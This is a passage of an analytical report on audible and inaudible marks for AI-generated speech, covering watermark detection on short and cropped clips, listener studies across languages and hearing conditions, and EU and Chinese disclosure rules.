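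Results in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* fit the square-root rule well. The paper's watermark, Redwing, steers a speech generator's choice of tokens. The researchers tested it on 600 answers from Moshi lasting 3 to 16 seconds, with a false positive rate of about 1%. After eight passes through Moshi's codec, the detector found 39.5% of answers lasting up to 4 seconds, 75.8% of those lasting 4 to 8 seconds, 96.5% of those lasting 8 to 12 seconds, and all the longer ones. If the scores vary as in the model, the first three rates imply average scores of about 2.7, 3.6 and 4.8. Their ratio is 1 : 1.4 : 1.8, close to the 1 : 1.3 : 1.7 ratio between the square roots of the midpoints of the three length ranges.

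Without the extra codec passes, the detector found 75.6% of the shortest answers and 98.8% of the next group. But Moshi sometimes produces a three-second clip with no words, and such clips made up more than a third of the shortest answers. The paper's totals imply that the detector found about 81% of the shortest answers that contained words.

### Tests on short clips

Some watermarks need several seconds of speech because they hide so little data in each second. *DuraMark* (Mou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides one bit in each syllable by making it last an even or odd number of short frames. In tests on Mandarin at a false positive rate of 1%, with software transcribing the words, the detector found 94.2% of marked clips with 17 to 32 syllables, roughly three to eight seconds of speech, and 98.7% of those with 33 to 64. A one-second clip has only about five syllables, and five random bits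 match a given sequence once in 32 tries. Even if the detector read every syllable correctly, it would need at least seven, or about a second and a half of speech, to get the chance of an accidental match below 1%.

Watermarks that hide more bits per second can work on shorter clips. Ji and colleagues put about 30 bits into one-second clips and tried to read them back from the untouched clips and after seven kinds of distortion. The average bit error rate was 0.28% for their own DiscreteWM, 0.35% for Timbre and 2.58% for WavMark. Audiowmark could hardly fit a watermark into one second, so they tested it on whole utterances. *SyncGuard* (2025) reports reading 99.6% of the bits from half-second segments after noise was added.

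Ji and colleagues also calculate that 200 frames, or two-thirds of a second, can show that a watermark is present. In their example, the embedder alters 10% of the frames, and the detector flags 95% of the altered frames and 10% of the others. It would flag 37 frames in a marked clip and 20 in an unmarked one, a difference of four standard deviations, which would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but each frame shares four-fifths of its audio with the next. If errors came in runs of five, the difference would be only 1.8 standard deviations and would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

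Longer clips don't prevent every kind of error. In *MaskMark*, O’Reilly, Jin and colleagues tested three watermarks on two-second excerpts. The detector for one of them, an earlier design called DNN-A, matched about 4% of unmarked clips exactly to a message from its training, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate below that. They suspect that training with only six messages caused this. *XAttnMark* (2025) reports detection accuracy of 98.6% to 99.3% at every length from one to ten seconds, though on music. Accuracy barely changed with length, which suggests that most of the remaining errors weren't caused by too little audio.

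### Cutting a clip from a longer recording

A short excerpt can be harder to check than a short complete recording, because it starts at an unknown point in the watermark's pattern. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* reports that Redwing's detection rate fell to 2% or 3% when half of each clip was cropped away. The detector tries shifts of only two frames in either direction, and the crop had removed many more than that from the start. Even shifting Moshi's speech by half a frame, 40 milliseconds, reduced detection to 9%, though a shift of one whole frame did not lower it.

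A wider search should recover much of this, but it also makes a high score by chance more likely. The paper's formula for a false positive rate of 1% gives a threshold of 3.5 for the current search. Searching 100 frames in each direction, or eight seconds, raises it to about 4.5. By the square-root rule, a clip would have to be about 60% longer for its average score to reach the new threshold. The detector would also have to try several positions within each frame, which would raise the threshold a little further.

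*Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) reports that a different token watermark can be detected reliably in randomly cropped segments longer than five seconds. That figure may not apply to other speech generators. When the Redwing researchers adapted the same watermark to Moshi, they detected it in only 4.7% of complete answers.

Post-hoc watermarks survived the same crop better. The detectors for Timbre and CRAW still detected the watermark in every clip, while WavMark's detection rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points and AudioSeal's by 17 to 25. *CRAW* explains that Timbre repeats its message in every frame and averages what it reads over time, so it doesn't matter which frames remain. Wen and colleagues found that Timbre kept nearly all its bits until they had cut 90% of the audio, whereas AudioSeal's message eventually became unreadable.

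Averaging scores over a whole clip can make a detector miss the mark when only part of the clip is synthetic. Suppose someone inserts one second of AudioSeal-marked speech into nine seconds of real speech. Even if AudioSeal's detector labels every sample correctly, the average is only 0.1, below the default threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't flag the clip. A detector can instead score each second separately and use the highest score, as MaskMark does, but this produces more false positives. If each second has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a ten-second clip has a nearly 10% chance.

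### Finding where the mark is

AudioSeal's detector gives a probability for every audio sample, so it can also locate a marked stretch. San Roman and colleagues watermarked part of each ten-second clip and measured the intersection over union, which is the amount of audio both marked and flagged divided by the amount marked or flagged, with 1 being perfect. For one marked second, they report 0.99 for AudioSeal and 0.35 for WavMark, but their appendix gives 0.80 for AudioSeal in a test described the same way.

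If the detector flags the entire marked second, a score of 0.99 means it also flags about a hundredth of a second of unmarked speech, and 0.80 means a quarter of a second, or about one syllable. For WavMark, 0.35 would mean almost two extra seconds, because its search labels each entire one-second window that seems to match. This precision matters when someone replaces a single word, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the square-root model, a marked word lasting 0.3 seconds has a separation of only 1.1, so the detector would find it about 11% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%.

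*WaveVerify* (2025) reports better localisation than AudioSeal after random parts of the marked audio are removed. WaveVerify's intersection over union stayed at 0.98 or higher with up to 90% removed, while AudioSeal's fell to 0.65 with 70% removed. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) identifies separate two-second chunks and scores perfectly when an edit replaces whole chunks, which its design more or less guarantees. If someone inserted half a second in the middle of a chunk, the detector could only narrow the edit down to the two seconds around it.

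### What searching costs

WavMark's detector needs a complete one-second block. If the blocks follow one another without gaps, a random 1.5-second excerpt contains a complete block half the time, and a two-second excerpt always does. The detector searches for the block by checking windows that start 0.05 seconds apart.

Ten random synchronisation bits match once in 1,024 tries, so at 20 tries a second, unmarked audio produces a false match every 51 seconds on average. A one-second clip has only one possible window and a 0.1% chance of a false match. For a ten-second clip, the chance rises to about 16% if the windows are independent. But neighbouring windows share most of their audio, so false matches probably cluster and affect fewer clips.

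The choice of pattern also matters because WavMark is biased towards zeros. If, for illustration, each bit had a 62% chance of being 0, a pattern of ten zeros would match by chance every 6 seconds and a pattern of ten ones only every 13 minutes.

Checking more bits makes false matches much rarer. The average wait for one rises to 55 minutes with 16 random bits and to nearly seven years with all 32. The detector can only check these bits if it knows which message to expect. One rule used by Kazempourradi and colleagues requires enough matching bits that the chance of accidentally matching a given message is at most one in a million. A single 16-bit message can never meet that standard, because even a perfect match happens by chance more often than that. Reading the message in two separate seconds gives 32 bits to compare, of which 30 must match to meet the standard.

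### How much a listener needs to hear

Schneier and Raghavan want listeners to be able to recognize the mark within one second, but they report no test of this. Listeners can at least hear a fluctuation in that time, since Schoof and Rosen's noise bursts lasted only half a second and Arnal and colleagues' click trains lasted one second.

A simple model of how clip length affects the smallest depth people can hear treats each cycle as a separate piece of evidence, so a listener's sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of cycles. If sensitivity is also proportional to depth, quartering the clip's length doubles the smallest detectable depth. If sensitivity is proportional to the square of the depth, the smallest detectable depth rises by only about 40%. The predictions below cover both cases and assume that listeners can only just hear a depth of 10% in half a second of noise.

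| Length of noise | Cycles at 30 Hz | Predicted smallest detectable depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 | 15–22% |
| 0.25 s | 7–8 | 12–14% |
| 0.5 s | 15 | 10% |
| 1 s | 30 | 7–8% |

A listener hears less of the modulation in speech than in noise of the same length, because it is hard to hear in pauses and short consonants. If vowels make up half of a one-second clip, they contain about 15 cycles, divided among four or five syllables. If the ear combines these as well as 15 consecutive cycles, a 25% mark would still be two and a half times as deep as the smallest detectable modulation. An attentive listener in a quiet room would then probably hear it within a second.

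One second is plausibly enough to hear the mark, but recognising it as a sign of AI may take longer. A single fluttering "yes" could come from a hoarse speaker or a brief fault on the line. Over several seconds, the sister could notice that the flutter continues at the same rate through every word, whereas interference from a bad connection usually comes and goes.

Researchers could find out by varying clip length in the listening test proposed earlier, using marked and unmarked clips from half a second to eight seconds long. Each person should hear a given recording at only one length, since hearing a long version would reveal the answer for a short one. The analysis should account for several clips being from the same recording. Kazempourradi and colleagues do this for watermarks because altered copies of one recording tend to pass or fail together.

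### Tones and disclaimers in excerpts

Modulation runs through the whole voice, so every excerpt that contains speech contains some of it. An earcon or a spoken disclaimer occupies only part of the recording. If a mark lasts s seconds and starts again every P seconds, a random clip of L seconds contains the whole mark with a probability of

(L − s) ÷ P

for values between 0 and 1. If a two-second tone repeats every 30 seconds, a random five-second clip contains the whole tone 10% of the time. It contains at least part of the tone (L + s) ÷ P, or 23%, of the time, but a listener may not recognise a fragment. Only a clip of 32 seconds or more is certain to contain the whole tone.

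Short marks repeated frequently are much easier to catch in a short clip than longer marks repeated less often, even when both take up the same share of the recording. All three marks in this table take up 6% or 7%.

| Inserted mark | Whole mark in a 1 s clip | In a 5 s clip | In a 15 s clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s earcon every 5 s | 14% | 94% | 100% |
| 2 s tone every 30 s | 0% | 10% | 43% |
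| 4 s spoken sentence every 60 s | 0% | 2% | 18% |

A company would have to weigh this against the annoyance of a beep twelve times a minute. A disclaimer at the start of a recording is the least annoying, but any excerpt that begins later won't include it.

These probabilities apply to clips cut at random, but people who share a quotation choose where to cut. Even someone not trying to hide the mark would probably leave out a tone that interrupts the speech. There are 28 seconds between the two-second tones, enough for several sentences, and 4.7 seconds between the short earcons, enough for about 20 syllables. A company could play the earcon over the voice instead of between sentences. An editor would then have to keep it, cut the words beneath it, or use software to separate the two sounds.

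## Do the marks work across languages and listeners?

Without any mark, people can tell synthetic speech from real speech a little better than by guessing. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 260 people judged single clips in English or Mandarin and correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real recordings. Another 269 people heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time, but someone who receives a voice message rarely has a real recording of the same words to compare. The experiment used only one woman's voice in each language. Its speech generator was already dated, so the results mainly show how well people could detect synthetic speech a few years ago.

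Newer studies use better fakes. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 American speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs and had 300 people judge single clips. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments through an online game that used English speech from 138 systems. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested two Czech forensic examiners who compare voices for the police.

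| Study | Listeners | Fakes identified | Real speech identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 260 | 73% | 68% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |
| Malinka and colleagues, ElevenLabs fakes in Czech | 2 examiners | 63% | 66% |

The examiners appeared to use very different thresholds for calling speech fake, which their average scores do not show. In Czech, one recognised all 16 genuine sentences but only 4 of 16 ElevenLabs fakes, while the other caught all 16 fakes but accepted only 5 of the genuine sentences.

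Müller and Choong's players did worst on fakes from commercial services, identifying 61% of them. They recognised 64% of the real clips, down from 73% for players of the same game in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), and Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech. That may be right, but some of the real clips in the new game come from collections published after 2021 and may be harder to judge.

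At the 2026 rates, someone screening the earlier 100,000 messages would catch 71 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly accuse almost 36,000 human speakers. In daily life people aren't looking for fakes, so they would accuse fewer speakers and miss more clones. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners tended to judge voice clones as human. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic and did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Labels about where a recording came from had no overall effect.

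### Does knowing the language help?

Knowing the language probably helps listeners detect synthetic speech only a little, if at all. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) repeats the earlier finding that native speakers had an advantage and older people were easier to fool. Müller and Choong, with almost four times as many players as in 2021, found no significant advantage for native English speakers and no meaningful trend with age. Their age analysis stops at 49, so it provides little evidence about pensioners.

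Other studies have mixed results. *Perceptual Evaluation of Synthetic Voice Detection with Dysphonic Speakers* (Romero, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 native Spanish speakers did better than chance on healthy Spanish voices but were close to guessing on English ones. The listeners heard all the Spanish clips first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Malinka and colleagues' examiners identified 65% of ElevenLabs sentences in English, their second language, and 63% in Czech.

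Mai and colleagues found no significant difference between English and Mandarin, but everyone judged a language they spoke fluently, so this doesn't settle whether the marks work across languages and listeners. The fakes in their study were about equally convincing in the two languages. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) found a larger gap, with Germans judging 59% of audio clips correctly, Americans 51% and Chinese participants 52%. The German speech generator may have been worse, or the German listeners may have been better at judging the clips.

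*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 listening studies. Five found that listeners detected fakes with 60% to 80% accuracy, and six found lower accuracy, down to 16% for clips that mixed real and cloned speech. Language matters less than the quality of the fake, which can change average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

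### Would everyone hear a robot?

Schneier and Raghavan, writing on Schneier on Security, call the ring modulator "universally 'robotic sounding' because of its historical usage for depicting robots". But if listeners learned this association from films and television, the effect should sound less robotic to people who have never heard characters such as the Daleks.

Listeners can hear the mark without knowing what it means. Whether they hear it depends on the sound and their hearing, and there is some reason to expect similar results across languages. The modulation formula does not depend on the words, and Arnal found little roughness in ordinary English, French or Mandarin speech, so the mark should stand out in all three. Unlike a spoken disclaimer, it also needs no translation.

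The evidence that people everywhere would know what the mark means is much weaker. In Mai and colleagues' study, both English and Mandarin listeners gave "robotic" (in Chinese 机械, "mechanical") as a reason for their answers, so both groups have the idea of a machine-like voice. But they gave the same kinds of reasons for right and wrong answers, and none of the voices carried a mark.

Another problem is that modulation changes almost none of the cues listeners say they use to judge whether a voice is human. San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, asked 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners to explain their judgments of 40 interview clips, half of them cloned. The listeners mostly mentioned intonation, rhythm, fluency, pauses, speed, breathing and laughter. The two groups shared many cues but differed in what made a voice sound human to them.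 In Mai and colleagues' study, English listeners mentioned breathing more often, while Mandarin listeners mentioned cadence and the pacing between words. A good clone with a 30 Hz flutter still has human-sounding breaths, pauses and laughter, so a listener who doesn't know the standard may think they are hearing a person on a bad line.

People would therefore have to learn the mark. Training them to spot unmarked fakes has achieved little. Mai and colleagues played five examples to half their listeners, which raised a confidence-weighted accuracy score by about 4 points. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but not how well they distinguished those voices from human ones. A standard mark should be easier to learn than the faint and varied traces in unmarked fakes, because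 every marked voice would share the same audible feature.

Researchers could test whether the marks are universal by playing marked and unmarked speech to people in several countries, then giving them a one-minute lesson and repeating the test with new clips. If the countries differ before the lesson but not after it, the association between the mark and synthetic speech varies between cultures, and people can learn it quickly. If they still differ afterwards, the language or the recordings may affect how well people hear the mark.

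### Creak and tone

Creaky voice, whose pulse rate can fall in the proposed range of 30 to 80 Hz, can change the meaning of words in some languages, though not in English. *Separated and reunified*, a study of Cantonese voice quality, explains that Vietnamese and Burmese use voice quality together with pitch to distinguish words. In Mandarin and Cantonese, creak merely tends to accompany low pitch.

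Creak may help listeners identify tones in Cantonese, which has a low level tone and an extra-low one. Creak is most frequent on the extra-low tone, and Yu and Lam found that adding it made listeners more likely to identify the extra-low tone correctly when the alternative was the low one. *Separated and reunified* contrasts their study with a later one, so the effect may be weaker than it first appeared.

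Listeners who mistook a 30 Hz flutter for creak might hear some low tones as extra-low. I expect this to be uncommon because creak consists of separate, uneven pulses with near-silence between them, while a 25% modulation is shallow and perfectly regular. The mark also covers every syllable, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and listeners may learn to ignore it.

Creak can also hide the mark from listeners. If the vocal folds open 40 times a second, the voice's amplitude already fluctuates by almost 100% at 40 Hz, which makes the mark's 25% fluctuation at 30 Hz hard to hear. Software should have less trouble, since the mark still produces a separate peak at 30 Hz unless the creak has the same rate.

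The amount of creak in a test depends on what the speakers are doing. *The quantitative prevalence of creaky voice (vocal fry) in varieties of English* describes a study in which six 20-year-old American women creaked considerably more often when talking to a friend than when reading aloud. A detector tested only on audiobooks may therefore produce more false positives on phone calls.

Tone languages also depend on pitch, but at mild modulation depths the sidebands should blur it only slightly. The modulation multiplies the voice by a number that is always positive, so it makes each pulse of the vocal folds stronger or weaker but barely changes the interval between pulses, which sets the pitch. Full ring modulation, however, replaces the harmonics that carry the pitch.

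Mild modulation could still cause problems when the voice's pitch is exactly twice the modulation rate. At a pitch of 120 Hz and a rate of 60 Hz, successive pulses can alternate between 1.25 and 0.75 times their original strength. The pattern then repeats 60 times a second instead of 120, and a listener may hear a rougher voice or one an octave lower. A level tone can stay at this pitch, while a rising or falling tone passes through it quickly. With rates from 50 to 80 Hz, the problem would occur at pitches of 100 to 160 Hz, which are common in men's speech. With a rate of 30 Hz, it would occur at 60 Hz, which is another reason to prefer the bottom of the range. Both the problem and the remedy are predictions that a word-identification test in Cantonese or Vietnamese could check.

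### Hearing loss and cochlear implants

The older listeners who did well in Schoof and Rosen's tests had near-normal hearing, but many older people don't. The predictions below come from how damaged ears and hearing devices work, not from tests of the mark.

Hearing loss often affects high frequencies most. The modulation is on every harmonic, so people who hear only the lower part of the voice should still hear it. A high-pitched earcon would be a worse choice for them.

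Damage to the inner ear can also make the mark more prominent. Quiet sounds become inaudible while loud ones stay about as loud as before, so loudness grows more steeply in between. If the range from the quietest sound someone can hear to the loudest she can bear shrinks from 100 dB to 50 dB, the 4.4 dB swing of a 25% mark takes up about 9% of her range instead of 4%. She might notice the mark more easily than other people and find it harsher.

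A hearing aid can reduce the modulation by compressing the range of levels. With a compression ratio of 2 to 1, a swing of 4.4 dB becomes 2.2 dB, a modulation depth of about 13%. As with automatic gain control, this happens only if the aid reacts within a single cycle of the modulation.

A cochlear implant splits sound into bands and uses the envelope of each band to set the strength of the electrical pulses at an electrode. A 30 Hz flutter is part of the envelope, so the implant should pass it on. But wearers receive little of the fine detail that carries pitch and rely heavily on the envelope to follow speech, so the flutter may make them miss more words than people with normal hearing would. People with auditory neuropathy, which disrupts the timing of signals in the hearing nerve, may not notice the flutter at all.

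*AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (Acoustical Society of America, 2026) reports that unmarked voice clones are more intelligible in noise than human speech, so a marked clone may be able to lose some clarity and still be as easy to understand as a human voice. Researchers could measure how much of that advantage a mark removes by counting the words that hearing-aid and implant wearers understand at mark depths of 0%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

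A rule requiring an audible mark would need to provide for people who can't hear it and people who can't follow the words because of it. The ease of removing the modulation helps here, because a phone or hearing aid could detect the mark, divide it out before playing the voice, and vibrate or show a notice instead. For deaf readers, captions would have to state that the voice is synthetic.

### People who might be taken for machines

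Many people have rough voices. Roughness, breathiness and unsteady pitch are signs of a disordered, or dysphonic, voice. Romero and colleagues tested whether listeners mistake dysphonic voices for synthetic ones. Their 80 clips came from 40 speakers, half of them dysphonic, and from ElevenLabs clones of all 40 voices.

Mild to moderate hoarseness (dysphonia) made Spanish voices seem more human. Listeners judged 75% of the real hoarse voices to be human, compared with 62% of the real healthy ones. They were also more likely to accept hoarse clones than healthy clones, so they weren't better at telling real from fake. With severe dysphonia, they were close to guessing. The English voices showed no clear effect, and each dysphonic group had only five speakers per language.

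So listeners now seem to take a little roughness as a sign that a speaker is human. A standard that teaches people to hear roughness as a sign of AI could reverse this. Suppose 1% of human speakers have voices rough enough that listeners take them for marked speech half the time. Among the earlier 100,000 messages, listeners would mistake about 500 people for machines, five times the number of synthetic messages. Software could make fewer of these mistakes by checking whether the flutter stays at exactly 30 Hz for several seconds, which no hoarse speaker's voice does.

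A harder problem is that listeners may mistake people who use electronic speech aids for AI. Some people who have lost their larynx hold a buzzing device, an electrolarynx, against the neck and shape its sound into words with the mouth. The buzz is steady and mechanical, so a listener who has learned that buzzing voices belong to AI may hang up. A detector that responds only to 30 Hz should not respond to a device that buzzes at, say, 100 Hz.

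Other people speak by typing words that a speech generator says aloud. Schneier and Raghavan ask companies that provide voice synthesis "in any form" to add the modulation, which would mark these users' speech too. A company could exempt them after checking who they are, but it would then be running an unmarked service that scammers would want to use.

### Inaudible watermarks by language and speaker

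The detector for an inaudible watermark may work better for some voices than for others, even though listeners don't need to understand the mark. *AudioMarkBench*, by Liu and colleagues, is unusual in testing for this. It used 800 clips in each of 25 languages, with equal numbers of men and women and of speakers in their teens, twenties, thirties and forties.

Differences between groups appeared once the researchers damaged or attacked the clips. After they added random noise, detectors for all three watermarks missed more women's clips than men's. The attack that used full knowledge of the detector also worked better on women's voices. After compression with EnCodec, AudioSeal wrongly flagged more unmarked recordings of women than of men. Results did not differ consistently between age groups, but the collection contains no speakers over 49.

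Pitch may explain part of the gap between the sexes. A voice at 100 Hz has 40 harmonics up to 4,000 Hz, while one at 200 Hz has only 20. The higher voice therefore has fewer strong parts that can mask a watermark, and noise can more easily cover whatever lies between the harmonics. Researchers could test this conjecture by comparing high- and low-pitched speakers of the same sex.

The language results follow no simple pattern. Detectors missed fewer Georgian clips than average under several kinds of damage. For Esperanto, AudioSeal's detector missed fewer clips than usual and WavMark's missed more, so a language's difficulty can depend on the detector. Some outliers are also likely due to chance, since even if all 25 languages were alike, about one would fall outside its 95% margin of error in each test. The recordings come from Common Voice, whose volunteers use their own devices, so some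 apparent differences between languages may come from differences between microphones.

Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven watermark benchmarks for text, images, video and sound in *Who Gets Flagged?* and found that only *AudioMarkBench* reported results by language or population group. They suggest that watermarks may interact with pitch in tone languages such as Mandarin, Vietnamese and Yoruba. That is plausible, but the languages Liu and colleagues single out, Georgian and Esperanto, are not tone languages. The collection does include Mandarin, Cantonese and Thai, which are tone languages.

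A later test found much larger differences between languages. *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking* (Zheng, Hua and Miao, 2026) used AudioSeal to hide 192 bits in English, French, German and Spanish speech that two systems had altered to disguise the speaker. AudioSeal recovered every bit from about 99% of undamaged clips. After echo was added to speech from one of the systems, T24, it recovered every bit from 87.7% of German clips but only 10.0% of Spanish clips. After MP3 compression, the figures for T24 were 99.5% and 65.8%.

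The difference looks larger than it is because a single wrong bit makes the whole message count as a failure. If bits fail independently with probability p, all 192 arrive intact with probability (1 − p)¹⁹², so a rate of 87.7% corresponds to about 0.07% wrong bits, and 10.0% to about 1.2%. The errors seem to cluster, so the true Spanish figure is probably higher, but across all four languages only 1.3% of the bits in T24's echoed speech were wrong. A detector that only had to establish whether a watermark was present might show hardly any difference.

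The speech generator matters as well as the language. The other system, which converts the original voice instead of generating speech from a transcript, showed much smaller differences between languages after MP3 compression. T24 imitates voices from a separate collection for each language, so its Spanish and German clips also copy different people's voices. Clip length doesn't explain the gap, since German kept its advantage under echo among clips of similar length.

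Other designs could depend on language more directly. *DuraMark* counts syllables, so its detector needs software that can transcribe the language accurately. A token watermark needs a codec that returns the same tokens it received, and a codec trained on little Thai may get more of them wrong. In the earlier example, a token cluster survived with probability 0.8 and the expected detection score was about 5. If the probability fell to 0.7 in another language, the score would be about 3.9, and a clip would have to be roughly 70% longer to reach the original score.

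Developers can measure both error rates and choose a threshold for each language. Software can usually identify the language from the clip. Setting thresholds by sex or age is more awkward because, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, a detector would first have to classify the speaker. Training on more women's voices, or strengthening the watermark where noise hides it, would avoid that step.

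## What must be audible, and what machine-readable, under current rules?

The European Union's AI Act requires both audible and machine-readable marks. Under Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, the company that provides a speech generator must add the machine-readable mark, and an organisation that uses the generator to make a deepfake must tell listeners that the speech is artificial. China requires an audible mark and leaves inaudible watermarks optional.

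| Rule | What people must hear | What software must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| EU, speech generators | Nothing | Signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, under a voluntary code |
| EU, voice assistants and phone agents | A statement that the voice is AI | The generator's mark, with possible exceptions for live speech |
| EU, audio deepfakes | A spoken disclaimer at the start | The generator's mark |
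| China | A spoken label or a set rhythm | Metadata; a watermark is optional |
| India | A disclosure before the content | Metadata or a similar record, where feasible |
| California | A disclosure only if the user wants one | A hidden disclosure |

### What EU providers must embed

The AI Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. The details are in a voluntary code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published in June 2026. In it, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues ask companies that sign the code to mark synthetic audio with both an inaudible watermark and digitally signed, time-stamped metadata stating that AI generated or altered the sound. A company may use a different technique, or only one, if it can show regulators that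 the result is at least as good.

The two layers broadly follow the advice of Serra and colleagues, whose study the Commission paid for. They reviewed research and standards, interviewed more than a dozen specialists and circulated a questionnaire. They concluded that no single technology meets all four requirements. Metadata is easy to strip, watermarks have trouble with robustness and interoperability, and forensic detectors generalise poorly. Fingerprinting, which compares a recording with a database of known ones, can't recognise new speech. Serra and colleagues wanted forensic detection as a further layer for unmarked speech, but the code makes it optional because the technology is not yet mature enough.

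Metadata and a watermark together protect less than two independent safeguards would, because the same event can destroy both. Suppose the metadata survives half the time and the watermark 80% of the time. If the failures were independent, at least one mark would survive 90% of the time. But re-recording and voice conversion always produce a new file without the old metadata. If the watermark fails only in cases like these, at least one mark survives 80% of the time, the same as with the watermark alone.

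Signatories must test their marks against common processing, such as compression, noise removal, cropping, pitch shifting and voice enhancement. They must also test playback through a loudspeaker followed by re-recording, and deliberate attacks that remove or copy a mark. The list is demanding, since a small pitch shift alone made all nine watermarks tested by Wen and colleagues nearly unreadable. But the code sets no minimum score. Companies use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and marks need only be as robust as is technically feasible. A company could therefore probably comply with a watermark that a voice converter erases, if nothing better was available.

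The code exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens from watermarking but has no such exemption for short audio, though companies must measure how accuracy varies with clip length.

### Finding the right detector

A free detector is of little use to the sister if she doesn't know which company's detector to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. The code lets them agree on a standard way to send a clip to many detectors, build a shared detector, or add a signpost, a publicly readable mark that identifies which detector to use. But someone could erase the signpost and leave the main watermark intact, and her software would then have to try every company's detector.

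The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) favour detectors that can run on a person's own device. That would suit encrypted messages, but it would also give attackers the white-box access used to defeat every watermark in *AudioMarkBench*. Running the detector on a company's server keeps its network secret, but the code requires the company to delete each submitted clip immediately after checking it. The company may keep limited data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse, but without the old clips it will have more trouble noticing when someone is testing slightly altered copies.

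### Deadlines and signatories

Generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) attributes this extension to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026) confirms in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period has ended, but it is too early to say how many companies have complied.

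By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. ElevenLabs, whose voice clones fooled many listeners in the studies described earlier, is not on the list. The Commission explains that the law still applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to convince national authorities case by case that their methods are adequate.

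### What EU listeners must hear

In EU law, an audio deepfake is AI-generated or altered sound that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The code asks deployers to open one with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language, such as "This voice was generated by AI". The disclaimer can be in English or the language of the recording, so some listeners to a Hungarian deepfake might not understand it. If there is a screen, the deployer must also show a label with the letters "AI". For deaf people, Bontcheva and colleagues suggest a vibration before the audio plays.

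To account for shared excerpts, the code also requires deployers of long or live recordings to repeat the disclosure at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. It doesn't specify the interval. If a three-second reminder played every five minutes, a random 15-second clip would contain a whole reminder only 4% of the time.

A deployer may use an earcon instead of the spoken disclaimer if it also teaches the public what the sound means, for instance through an information campaign. Every broadcaster could then end up with its own sound and its own campaign, so the code provides for a task force to develop a common audio version of the EU's "AI" icon. The Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, but it does not appear to have announced a finished sound.

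Tests of the visual icon suggest that spoken words will probably work better than an earcon. People in several member states noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified". Like an icon without a word, an earcon requires people to know already what it means. Nobody seems to have compared spoken and wordless labels for synthetic speech, so this conclusion is inferred from the icon tests.

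Voice assistants and phone agents fall under a separate part of Article 50, which applies even when they don't imitate a real person. The European Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start of the conversation and, where appropriate, reminders during longer ones. Tones and earcons can help but are not enough alone, and neither is an inaudible watermark. The assistant must also identify itself as AI when someone asks.

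A provider can skip the announcement if it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI, and the guidelines list a robot voice as one factor in deciding this. But the Commission limits the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and says providers can't rely on it if the system's users include children, older people or others for whom the interaction is less obvious. A consumer assistant with a ring-modulated voice would almost certainly still need to say that it is AI, since some of Schneier's readers took the modulated voices for a bad connection.

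### China's rhythm

China's national standard GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, lets a service choose between a spoken label and a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI" (A is short-long, I is short-short). Without a pause between the letters, the same four sounds are the letter L. Few listeners know Morse code, so most have to learn what the rhythm means.

The rhythm is brief and needs no translation. In standard Morse timing, a long sound and the gap between letters each last three times as long as a short sound, and the gaps within a letter last as long as a short sound. If each short sound lasts a tenth of a second, the whole label takes 1.1 seconds.

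The rhythm should survive most ordinary processing. Playing a recording faster shortens every beep and gap by the same proportion, so the pattern stays the same. A phone line will carry the beeps if their pitch lies within the telephone band. In a room where echoes take half a second to fade by 60 dB, they fade by about 12 dB during the shortest gaps, so the beeps should remain distinct. Noise suppression is a greater threat because it may remove the beeps along with other non-speech sounds. These are predictions, since nobody seems to have published a test of the rhythm.

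A recording needs only one audible label, at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. A listener who stops early will miss a label at the end, and an editor can cut out a label anywhere in the recording. Services must also record the AI origin in the file's metadata, but they don't have to add a watermark. If someone cuts out the audible label and an app strips the metadata, the clip may carry no mark.

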